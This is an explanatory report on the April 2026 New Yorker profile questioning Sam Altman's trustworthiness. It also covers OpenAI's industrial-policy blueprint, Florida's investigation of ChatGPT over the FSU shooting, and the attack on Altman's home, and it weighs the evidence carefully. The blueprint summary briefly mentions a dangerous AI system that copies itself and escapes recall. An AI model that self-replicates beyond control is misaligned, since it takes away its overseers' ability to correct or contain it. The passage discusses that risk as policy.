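# The New Yorker profile of Sam Altman and Florida's investigation of ChatGPT, April 2026

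## What happened in the week of 6 April 2026?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Sam Altman is the company's chief executive. On Monday 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (from here on, "the profile") into whether Altman deserves trust. On Thursday 9 April, James Uthmeier, who as attorney general is Florida's chief legal officer, opened an investigation into ChatGPT's alleged part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The two matters were separate until 1 June, when Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally and quoted the profile in its complaint.

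OpenAI also published a 13-page paper that Monday, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" (the blueprint), on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI. Several commentators read the paper alongside the profile, and at least one found the shared date a little suspicious.

### OpenAI and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, under the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. The announcement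 listed four directors: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Late the next Tuesday, PBS (2023) reported, the company said it had agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board. Altman and the new chair, Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, told staff that the other members would be the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four earlier directors to keep a seat. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, dates Altman's formal return to 29 November.

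In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to advance its stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. It also owns 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the rest. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control". On paper it does, but the two boards have almost the same members. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, except Zico Kolter,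 who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

### The order of events

- Monday 6 April: Axios (2026) led its morning newsletter with a half-hour interview in which Altman presented the blueprint. OpenAI published the paper that day, and the profile went up on The New Yorker's website. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), out at 6:21 that evening, covered the profile and mentioned the policy proposals in its last line.
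- Thursday 9 April: Uthmeier announced Florida's investigation in a post and a video on social media.
- Friday 10 April: at about 4 a.m. someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It hurt no one, as Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, reported, and the police arrested a man who, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) described, had written about AI and "our impending extinction".

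Florida announced its investigation on Thursday 9 April, not on Wednesday 8 April as one local report says. WTXL, a Tallahassee television station, reproduced Uthmeier's post, which is dated 9 April and begins "Today, we launched an investigation". A Bloomberg notice, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026), is time-stamped 3:12 p.m. UTC on the 9th, which is late morning in Tallahassee.

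Uthmeier's post mentions neither the profile nor the blueprint, and the investigation seems to have had a local cause. Caputo (2026), in *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting*, credits another station, WCTV, with first reporting the accused gunman's ChatGPT logs. Uthmeier promised subpoenas, but his office would not say that day whether the inquiry was civil or criminal. The Florida Attorney General's Office later announced a criminal investigation in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

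### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments, wrote the blueprint. Its premise is that superintelligence is coming, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. Altman told Axios that this change calls for a new social contract on the scale of the American reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. The blueprint makes more than two dozen suggestions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). The first half covers money and work, and the second half covers safety.

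OpenAI argues that if AI takes over work that people now do for wages, company profits and investors' gains will rise while payrolls shrink. Taxes on wages pay for much of the American safety net, so the money would run short just as more people came to need it. OpenAI proposes relying more on taxes on capital, with higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and perhaps on automated labour. Firms that keep and retrain their workers would get incentives modelled on the existing tax credits for research.

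Axios considers a Public Wealth Fund the most radical idea in OpenAI's blueprint. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) both reported that AI companies would partly seed the fund, but the blueprint leaves government and the industry to work out where the first money should come from. It also contains no figure like the one in an earlier proposal of Altman's, which Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Under that proposal, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, which is $25 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

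OpenAI suggests that governments track measures of the jobs that AI displaces. When those measures crossed a preset threshold, unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash assistance would rise without a new vote, then fall back once conditions settled. Employers and unions would also run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and keep the shorter week if output held up. In a section on a "Right to AI", OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy and electricity, and asks governments to make it affordable.

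The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* gives the fullest summary of OpenAI's safety proposals. OpenAI wants "model-containment playbooks", plans that governments and companies would agree in advance for dealing with a dangerous system that is already loose, whether because someone has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or because it has begun to copy itself. OpenAI concedes that nobody could easily recall such a system. It also asks for audits, which would apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced models", and for a channel through which companies would report incidents and near misses to a public authority. One danger it lists is that the gains pile up in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

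The web page that accompanies the paper, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and as "a starting point for discussion". Altman told Axios, "Some will be good. Some will be bad." The company invited comments by email, offered research grants of up to $100,000 plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, and promised discussions at a new office in Washington from May. On 9 June OpenAI added that it had received more than 400 responses, had stopped taking new ones and was reviewing candidates for the grants.

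### How people received it

The warmest response came from Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, who wrote that Big Tech's proposals deserve suspicion but that this one was "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything American politicians had produced. Specialists approved of it only in part. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), the main early report on the reaction, included comments from the economist Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office. Velasco agreed that governments lag behind and said the paper was useful for setting the agenda, but was concerned that OpenAI has more at stake in the conversation than anyone and thought it should not be the one to end it. Soribel Feliz, who had advised the US Senate on AI, had heard the same ideas in nine Senate sessions in 2023 and 2024. "The ideas are not wrong," Feliz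 said, but Feliz saw no mechanism for carrying them out.

The harshest criticism in Goldman's report came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Leicht argued that changes this large need years of political work and will not happen just because a company has listed them. If OpenAI does not do that work, he said, the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". In other words, OpenAI could point to the paper whenever someone accused it of opposing rules, and go on opposing them.

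The evidence for that reading is what OpenAI and its executives had already done. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs industry-friendly AI policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed out that the fund was campaigning against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who wrote New York's AI safety law. Encode has its own dispute with OpenAI, which Calvin accuses of trying to intimidate critics. Calvin still thought that the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good and that the paper was better than earlier ones.

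OpenAI's earlier opposition to SB 1047 is more awkward for the company. The California bill would have required outside audits of the most advanced models and reports of safety incidents, and would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares the bill with the blueprint, which has a counterpart to each of these measures. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Salvaggio allows for a kinder explanation, that OpenAI objected to a single state making the rules or to the details of the bill. That is possible, since a company can want a national audit regime and dislike a Californian one, but it would be easier to believe if the blueprint had said what a good audit law looks like.

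People who worry about losing control of AI had a different complaint. In the blog post *OpenAI #16*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls the paper "a PR stunt" that treats superintelligence as a problem of jobs and redistribution, as one might have treated the car or the internet. He likes the idea of containment playbooks but doubts that OpenAI understands how hard containment would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, was glad that the company mentioned loss of control at all, but thought that a promise to try to contain the result fell far short of what is needed given the danger.

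Most of the critics wanted OpenAI to prove its good faith by spending money and political capital on its own proposals. By September it had at least changed its public position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI is pushing Congress for mandatory national safety rules and will support state laws in the meantime. That goes further than the blueprint's "starting point", though a blog post requires little money or political capital.

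### Was the timing more than coincidence?

The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* comes closest to alleging that the timing was planned, saying that the blueprint "conveniently" came out on the same day as the profile. It does not pursue the point, and mainly argues that OpenAI wanted something to show Democrats in case they won the midterm elections in November. Mother Jones (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, used both documents to portray an "authoritarian Silicon Valley leader" whose whims shape an industry and its regulation. It also called the proposals "a desperate PR move", but tied that to OpenAI's decision to give its next model only to selected companies, which Axios reported three days after the blueprint appeared. Salvaggio linked the contents of the two documents, suggesting that the blueprint might extend the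 pattern of public statements and private contradictions described in the profile, an argument that does not depend on when they appeared.

None of these writers offers evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of the profile, though it had the opportunity. Farrow and Marantz worked on the piece for a year and a half, interviewed Altman and put specific allegations to the company, so OpenAI knew that something critical was coming, but there is no evidence that it knew the publication date. The launch was certainly planned in advance, since Altman had already given Axios an interview.

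The preparation also counts against the idea that OpenAI wrote the blueprint as a reply. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI employee whose comments thezvi reproduces, described leading a group of researchers who suggested many of the proposals and gave extensive feedback on all of them. That sounds like more than a few days' work, and the grants and the Washington office needed planning too. OpenAI also had other reasons to publish in early April. The Next Web noted that Congress was preparing to debate AI legislation and that OpenAI was getting ready to sell shares to the public. OpenAI could still have finished the paper earlier and chosen the Monday to blunt the profile, but that is a guess, and coincidence explains the known facts equally well.

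## What did the New Yorker profile say about Altman, and on what evidence?

The profile is about 17,000 words long and is headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Farrow and Marantz report that many people who worked closely with Altman came to believe that he tells different people different things and that they could not rely on what he told them. Some would object to that in any chief executive, while others think it is dangerous in Altman's case because of what OpenAI is trying to build.

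The New Yorker profile's case against Altman depends on many smaller incidents rather than one decisive lie, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. Marantz, one of its authors, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the magazine's editor, David Remnick, that even the internal memos behind the 2023 firing contain no smoking gun, only "a pattern of behavior".

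### The interviews and the documents

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the true figure was well over a hundred and that they had chosen to play it down. They also spoke to Altman six times according to Remnick, or more than a dozen times according to Farrow, who counted the final fact-check. Farrow said sources were very wary of being quoted when the reporting began and much more open by the end, but several of the harshest quotations are still anonymous.

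The authors also obtained two sets of documents. For one of them, Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, compiled some seventy pages of personnel documents and messages from Slack, the company's internal chat service, at the request of other directors, and added his own explanations. Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*, which reproduces long passages of the profile, quotes the authors as writing that these memos "have not previously been disclosed in full". ForkLog dates them to autumn 2023 and reports that they concerned Brockman as well as Altman. One memo begins with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", whose first item is "Lying".

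The other set is more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research until he left in 2020. Tech Brew quotes his conclusion: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Both men now run competitors of OpenAI and could gain if investors and customers lost confidence in Altman. Sutskever heads Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and is OpenAI's closest rival. But Amodei took his notes as an OpenAI employee and Sutskever wrote his memos while on its board, before they ran competing companies, so commercial rivalry can't explain what they wrote. A more serious problem is that both were parties to the disputes they describe. Someone who assembles a file on his boss for the directors will naturally pick the messages that support his case, so the messages themselves are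 better evidence than Sutskever's commentary on them.

The profile's case is stronger because Amodei and Sutskever complained of similar behaviour, and Amodei had left OpenAI about three years before Sutskever compiled anything. Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* notes that the profile presents their concerns as separate but broadly aligned. But the two men had been colleagues and may well have discussed Altman with each other, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

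Fortune (2025), drawing on the journalist Karen Hao, had already reported some of this. It described Sutskever's view that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Farrow and Marantz added the documents and many of the incidents behind those opinions.

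### Misleading the board

Sutskever alleged in the memos that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety procedures. This is one man's accusation, and its strength depends on the messages attached to the memos.

The profile's account of a phone call after the firing has weaker support. The directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and according to unnamed people on the call, he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters that he did not recall the exchange, and attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. An unnamed director took the remark to mean that Altman lies to people and was not going to stop, but someone who felt under attack for being too eager to please might have said the same thing.

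Farrow attaches more importance to the investigation that followed. The directors who left after Altman's return had made an outside investigation a condition of leaving, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose reports on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom ran to hundreds of pages. This time the lawyers gave their findings orally to two directors whom Altman had helped to install, and the public got a statement of about 800 words. When the reporters asked Altman whether anyone else had heard the findings, he said he believed that everyone who joined the board later had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

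The reporters heard Altman make the disputed statement, so there is no doubt about what he said. The evidence that it was false comes from an anonymous source, but other directors could easily settle the question by saying whether they received the briefing.

Farrow also described a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. A lawyer in the meeting warned that voting no might attract too much scrutiny, and the company recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this version. Even if it is accurate, it is evidence about how the company kept its records and only weak evidence about Altman's own honesty.

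### Safety approvals

The claims about safety approvals are among the easiest to check, because approvals should leave records. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* describes two such claims. According to one, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. When a director asked for the documentation, the assurance turned out to be wrong.

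The other comes from Sutskever's memos. Altman had played down the need for safety approvals in a conversation with Murati, citing the company's general counsel. Murati asked the general counsel, who said he was "confused where sam got that impression". The missing capital letter suggests a typed message. If so, this is among the strongest evidence in the profile, because it is a written answer from an identifiable person who wasn't one of Altman's accusers. Altman may have misunderstood the general counsel. Either way, directors who are trying to oversee safety have a problem if the chief executive keeps wrongly telling people that a check has happened or isn't necessary.

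A larger allegation is that OpenAI did not keep its promises. In mid-2023 it publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. Farrow and Marantz report that the team got 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. The 1% to 2% figure comes from insiders. Jan Leike, who led the team, is a named witness to the wider complaint. He wrote to the board that the company was going off the rails on its safety mission. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or something close to it, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

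The shortfall looks bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't by itself show that Altman lied, because a company can make a pledge sincerely and then break it when computing power runs short. Showing that he deceived people would require evidence of what he expected when OpenAI made the promise, or of what he told the team afterwards.

### Different promises to different people

The most detailed example comes from Amodei's notes. A clause in OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of principles, committed the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came closer to building AGI safely. Protecting this clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the veto was in the contract, and Amodei read the passage aloud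 to him and eventually had another colleague confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

A named witness took notes, and a contract could settle whether the veto existed, but not what Altman said about it. Nor could the contract settle what was said at a later meeting, which Farrow described on the radio, attributing the story to someone who was there. Altman summoned Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and accused them of plotting against him, naming another executive as his source. They called in that executive, who denied having said any such thing, and Altman then denied having said so either.

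Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, which calls the profile "carefully adjudicated", remarks on how little Altman could remember when the reporters asked him about such incidents. This leaves his accusers' versions largely unopposed, though forgetting is not an admission, and some of these conversations took place six or seven years earlier.

The more recent examples depend less on anyone's memory. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or to launch autonomous weapons. Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic on those limits. According to Marantz, Altman was privately negotiating for the same contract, and OpenAI soon got it. Altman could have honestly supported Anthropic's limits and still wanted the contract, but his public statement was misleading if the talks had already begun.

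OpenAI's partners have a similar complaint. On the day OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide some of its models, it also announced a deal with Amazon for building AI agents. Both announcements are public. Unnamed Microsoft executives told the reporters that OpenAI could not deliver what it had promised Amazon without breaking its promise to Microsoft. That dispute is as much about technology and contract terms as about honesty. One of these executives said that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". A senior Microsoft executive, apparently the same one, saw "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. Farrow did not think the executive was accusing Altman of those men's crimes, only of deception that might one day look comparable in scale.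 The criticism is hard to weigh because Microsoft, as a large shareholder, has reason to want people to trust OpenAI, but is also defending its own side of a contract.

Some of the profile's other examples concern governments. Mother Jones highlighted its claim that Altman welcomed regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it, including in the European Union. The profile also says that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. An anonymous intelligence official who looked into the supposed project found no evidence of it and told the reporters that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

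The New Yorker profile also reports similar complaints from before OpenAI. It cites Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist*, which says that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice asked its board to fire him. Altman later ran Y Combinator, which invests in and advises very young companies. Its co-founder Paul Graham reportedly told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham is a prominent and well-informed critic, but the reporters learned of the remark as something he had said in private. Y Combinator's leaders have said that they did not fire Altman and only asked him to choose between their firm and OpenAI. Altman also says he was not fired.

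One of the more trivial examples is a story about table tennis. Colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a champion player, then found that he was one of the worst in the office. Altman says it was probably a joke. Farrow told the story to show that people noticed the habit even when Altman had nothing to gain. I would give the story little weight, as the profile does.

### "Will to power"

In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, Farrow and Marantz write that most of the people they spoke to shared Sutskever and Amodei's judgement that Altman has "a relentless will to power". They add that this sets him apart "even among industrialists who put their names on spaceships". They do not say how many people shared the judgement, and they present "a relentless will to power" as their own summary, not as a quotation from anyone.

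Mother Jones paraphrased this as saying that most of the interviewees "described Altman as someone with an unrelenting drive for more power", which is close to the original but makes the authors' summary sound like their sources' testimony. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* had used a blunter term before the profile came out, in the question "just how power-hungry is Altman".

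Remnick mentioned that Altman had once spoken of being more interested in power than in money. The source for that remark is a former employee's recollection. Several prominent investors, all unnamed, told the reporters that Altman freezes out investors who back OpenAI's competitors. National security officials and people in the industry worried about his pursuit of money from the Gulf states, and about a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that would use roughly as much electricity as Miami. They feared that an autocratic government could end up with control over some of the world's most powerful AI, a concern that would remain even if Altman had no interest in power for himself.

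The profile describes an early OpenAI plan to play China, Russia and the United States against one another. Farrow described it on the radio as a scheme to sell AGI to the highest bidder. The profile cites a named witness, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark said the aim was to make every country feel that it was dangerous not to fund OpenAI. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, and now says it was one of many ideas under discussion. Clark attributed the goal to Brockman, so the episode is better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders thought than of what Altman wanted.

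When Remnick asked what Altman wants, Farrow answered that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". That describes a man who adapts to whoever he is with, and it fits most of the incidents in the profile better than "relentless will to power" does. Both could be true, since agreeing with everyone is one way to gain power, but the evidence that he agrees with people is much stronger.

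### The "sociopathic" remark

The profile's most repeated lines come from one unnamed member of OpenAI's board. The board member called Altman "unconstrained by truth" and said he has two traits almost never seen in the same person: "a strong desire to please people" and be liked in every encounter, and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern for the consequences that may come from deceiving ...". Paragraph 32 of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces the quotation, with the same wording as Slashdot. PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s Trustworthiness* (2026) calls the speaker a former board member, while other accounts say only "board member".

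This is a severe thing to say about a chief executive, and it assumes that Altman deceives people. It is also narrower than later versions of the remark. The director said "almost" and was describing indifference only to the consequences of deceiving someone, not offering a diagnosis or saying that Altman has no conscience.

Farrow and Marantz write that this director was not the only person to use the word "sociopathic" unprompted. They quote Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who was in Y Combinator's first group with Altman and died in 2013. Shortly before his death, Swartz told a friend that Altman "can never be trusted" and added, "He is a sociopath. He would do anything." But Swartz was speaking more than two years before OpenAI existed, and the reporters could not ask him what he meant or had seen.

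Retellings merged the two remarks or dropped the qualifications. Futurism's *Janus Faced* reported that Altman was "a literal 'sociopath,' one OpenAI board member alleged", directly above the quotation in which the board member says something milder. Tom's Guide kept "almost" in its headline, but said the phrase referred to Altman's "leadership style". A reader posted a comment under Slashdot's summary headed "'Sociopath' is definitely the right word", which other users rated as insightful.

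Farrow has also quoted the director loosely. He told The Verge that by the end of the reporting there were "board members saying things like, 'He’s a pathological liar. He’s a sociopath.'" He may have been thinking of other interviews, since Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future* also reports that multiple sources used the word "sociopath" unprompted. A director may therefore have said it that flatly. But the director's quotation in the profile includes the word "almost", and neither version is a finding by the authors.

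### What counts in Altman's favour

Farrow told Remnick that after the reporting he did not think of Altman as a villain. He thinks that Altman often believes what he is saying at the time, and that Altman's explanation, a dislike of conflict, is very likely real. Sue Yoon, a former board member who let the reporters use her name, similarly said that Altman is no "Machiavellian villain", but can convince himself of the changing claims in his sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness".

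Yoon's description is hard to reconcile with lying, the first item on Sutskever's list. Lying normally means saying what you know to be untrue, and a man who has convinced himself that he means his latest promise isn't doing that. The result may be much the same for the people who relied on the promise, but the difference matters in judging whether Altman is dishonest or unreliable, and the profile has credible witnesses for both views.

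Rivals also told Farrow, often presenting this as common knowledge, that Altman pursues minors. Farrow spent months investigating the claim and found no evidence for it. He traced some of the material to intermediaries of Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, and said Musk had paid some of them. Altman's sister Annie has separately accused him of sexually abusing her, which he denies. The profile includes her allegation, and Farrow acknowledged limits to what he could verify independently.

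The profile also includes the views of Altman's supporters, who credit him with OpenAI's rapid growth and say he can work at the speed the industry demands. Farrow said he left some material out when Altman persuaded him that it would be sensational even if true. He also criticized the directors who fired Altman. One former member described that board as "very JV", American slang for a second-string team. Some of those involved now accept that they followed bad legal advice when they refused to explain themselves. Investors who fought to bring Altman back often did so without knowing what the complaints were.

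### What the authors left undecided

Farrow and Marantz ask whether the colleagues who fired Altman acted out of "alarmism and personal animus" or were right that he couldn't be trusted, but they don't give a verdict. Reaching one is difficult partly because their sources judge him by different standards. Those who think AI could kill everyone want someone of exceptional integrity in charge and consider even a run of small deceptions disqualifying. More commercially minded critics worry about disorder and broken agreements. A supporter can accept that many of the same incidents happened and regard them as ordinary behaviour for a founder.

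The New Yorker profile also leaves open whether Altman has changed. He told the reporters that his habit of pleasing people had caused trouble mostly earlier in his career and that he had at least partly overcome it. One prominent investor, who had given him the benefit of the doubt after the firing, disagreed, saying that nobody had since taken Altman "out behind the woodshed" as firmly as was necessary. Another thought Altman belonged near the bottom of the list of people who should build AGI, though several sources put Musk lower. SiliconANGLE repeated the profile's report that several executives connected to OpenAI had raised the idea of replacing Altman with Fidji Simo, one of his senior deputies.

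## How did Altman answer, and does the portrayal hold up?

Altman's general explanation to Farrow and Marantz was that he had been too eager to avoid conflict, and he said he did not remember many of the specific incidents. He was more forthcoming on other subjects, telling them, for example, that his "vibes" did not match traditional thinking about AI safety. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* notes that many of the most critical details in the profile came from Altman himself.

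Altman published his first long reply on Friday 10 April, four days after the profile and hours after the firebomb attack on his house. In it, he discussed the profile and the attack together.

### The attack on Altman's home

Altman wrote that the Molotov cocktail hit his house at 3:45 a.m. and bounced off. It set fire to an outside gate, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Prosecutors say he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

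State prosecutors charged him on 13 April with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. They also charged him with attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, Hayek (2026) reported in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*. In a separate case, described in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), federal prosecutors accuse him of attempting to destroy property with explosives and of possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. In their complaint, they allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he was motivated by opposition to AI, citing his writings against AI companies.

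Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was having an acute mental health crisis. "This case is a property crime at best," Ward told reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which would suspend the prosecution during treatment. The defence was not then asking for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

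Two days after the firebomb, the police arrested two people over gunfire near the house. Some early reports called the gunfire a second attack on Altman, but an OpenAI spokesperson said it had nothing to do with him.

### Did the profile put Altman in danger?

Altman came close to saying so. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes a passage in which he wrote, "There was an incendiary article about me a few days ago." He said someone had told him that the article was appearing at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed this aside, but now he was awake in the middle of the night and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later wrote on X that "incendiary" was a "bad word choice" after a "tough day".

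The known dates make it unlikely that the profile prompted the attack. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel in the city on 6 April, the day the profile went online. If prosecutors are right that he came to San Francisco to kill Altman, the profile could have given him the idea only if he read it and left Texas that same day. It could still have strengthened his resolve once he was there, but his reported writings are about human extinction, and the profile is mostly about whether Altman tells the truth.

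Zvi Mowshowitz also doubted the connection. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he guessed that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, was a likelier trigger. He noted that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Mowshowitz sympathized with Altman and accepted a "tough day" as an excuse, but he considered the profile fair and accurate as far as he could tell, and attributed anything incendiary in it to the facts it reported.

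Farrow stood by the piece in an interview with The Verge, whose host condemned the attacks. He said he was heartened by how widely the story had spread, and described the work as an attempt at something "forensic". The newsletter Stranger Than argued that people could condemn the violence without reservation and defend the reporting just as firmly. It also made a good practical argument that without reporters willing to check the rumours Musk's intermediaries were passing around, the public would have had only the rumours.

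Altman ended his post by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton found this unconvincing. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newton also contrasted Altman's statement that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies with OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill. The bill would protect OpenAI from liability for serious harm caused by its models, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but Altman's old statements and OpenAI's position on the bill are public, so readers can check them.

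### What Altman admitted

In the post, Altman apologized to people he had hurt and called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He wrote that he was not proud of his dislike of conflict, which he said had caused "great pain" to him and to the company. He said that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the previous board and that this had "led to a huge mess for the company". He also accepted that OpenAI, which is no longer a startup, needs to operate more predictably. He said he was proud of refusing to give Elon Musk sole control of the company.

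Altman concedes that he is averse to conflict and that this has caused problems, but he does not admit to deceiving anyone. His account fits the kinder of the profile's two readings, that he tells people what they would like to hear and means it at the time. Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that Altman is averse to conflict at all, but thought the phrase could explain a lot if it meant telling people whatever they wanted to hear.

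Altman's defenders went further than he did. One of them, Kelly Sims, described the profile as "a bunch of quarter-truths" that came "exclusively from someone's bitter competitors". The word "exclusively" is wrong, since the sources included Altman himself, former directors who run no AI company and executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) makes a milder complaint, that there is "very little new here". That is partly fair. The board's complaints had been public since 2023, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of Altman's, welcomed the profile because it supported what he had been writing for years. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus says the profile makes the case "significantly more strongly". The accusations aren't weaker for being old, though, and two inquiries, one earlier and one later,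 had a chance to test them.

### The law firm's review

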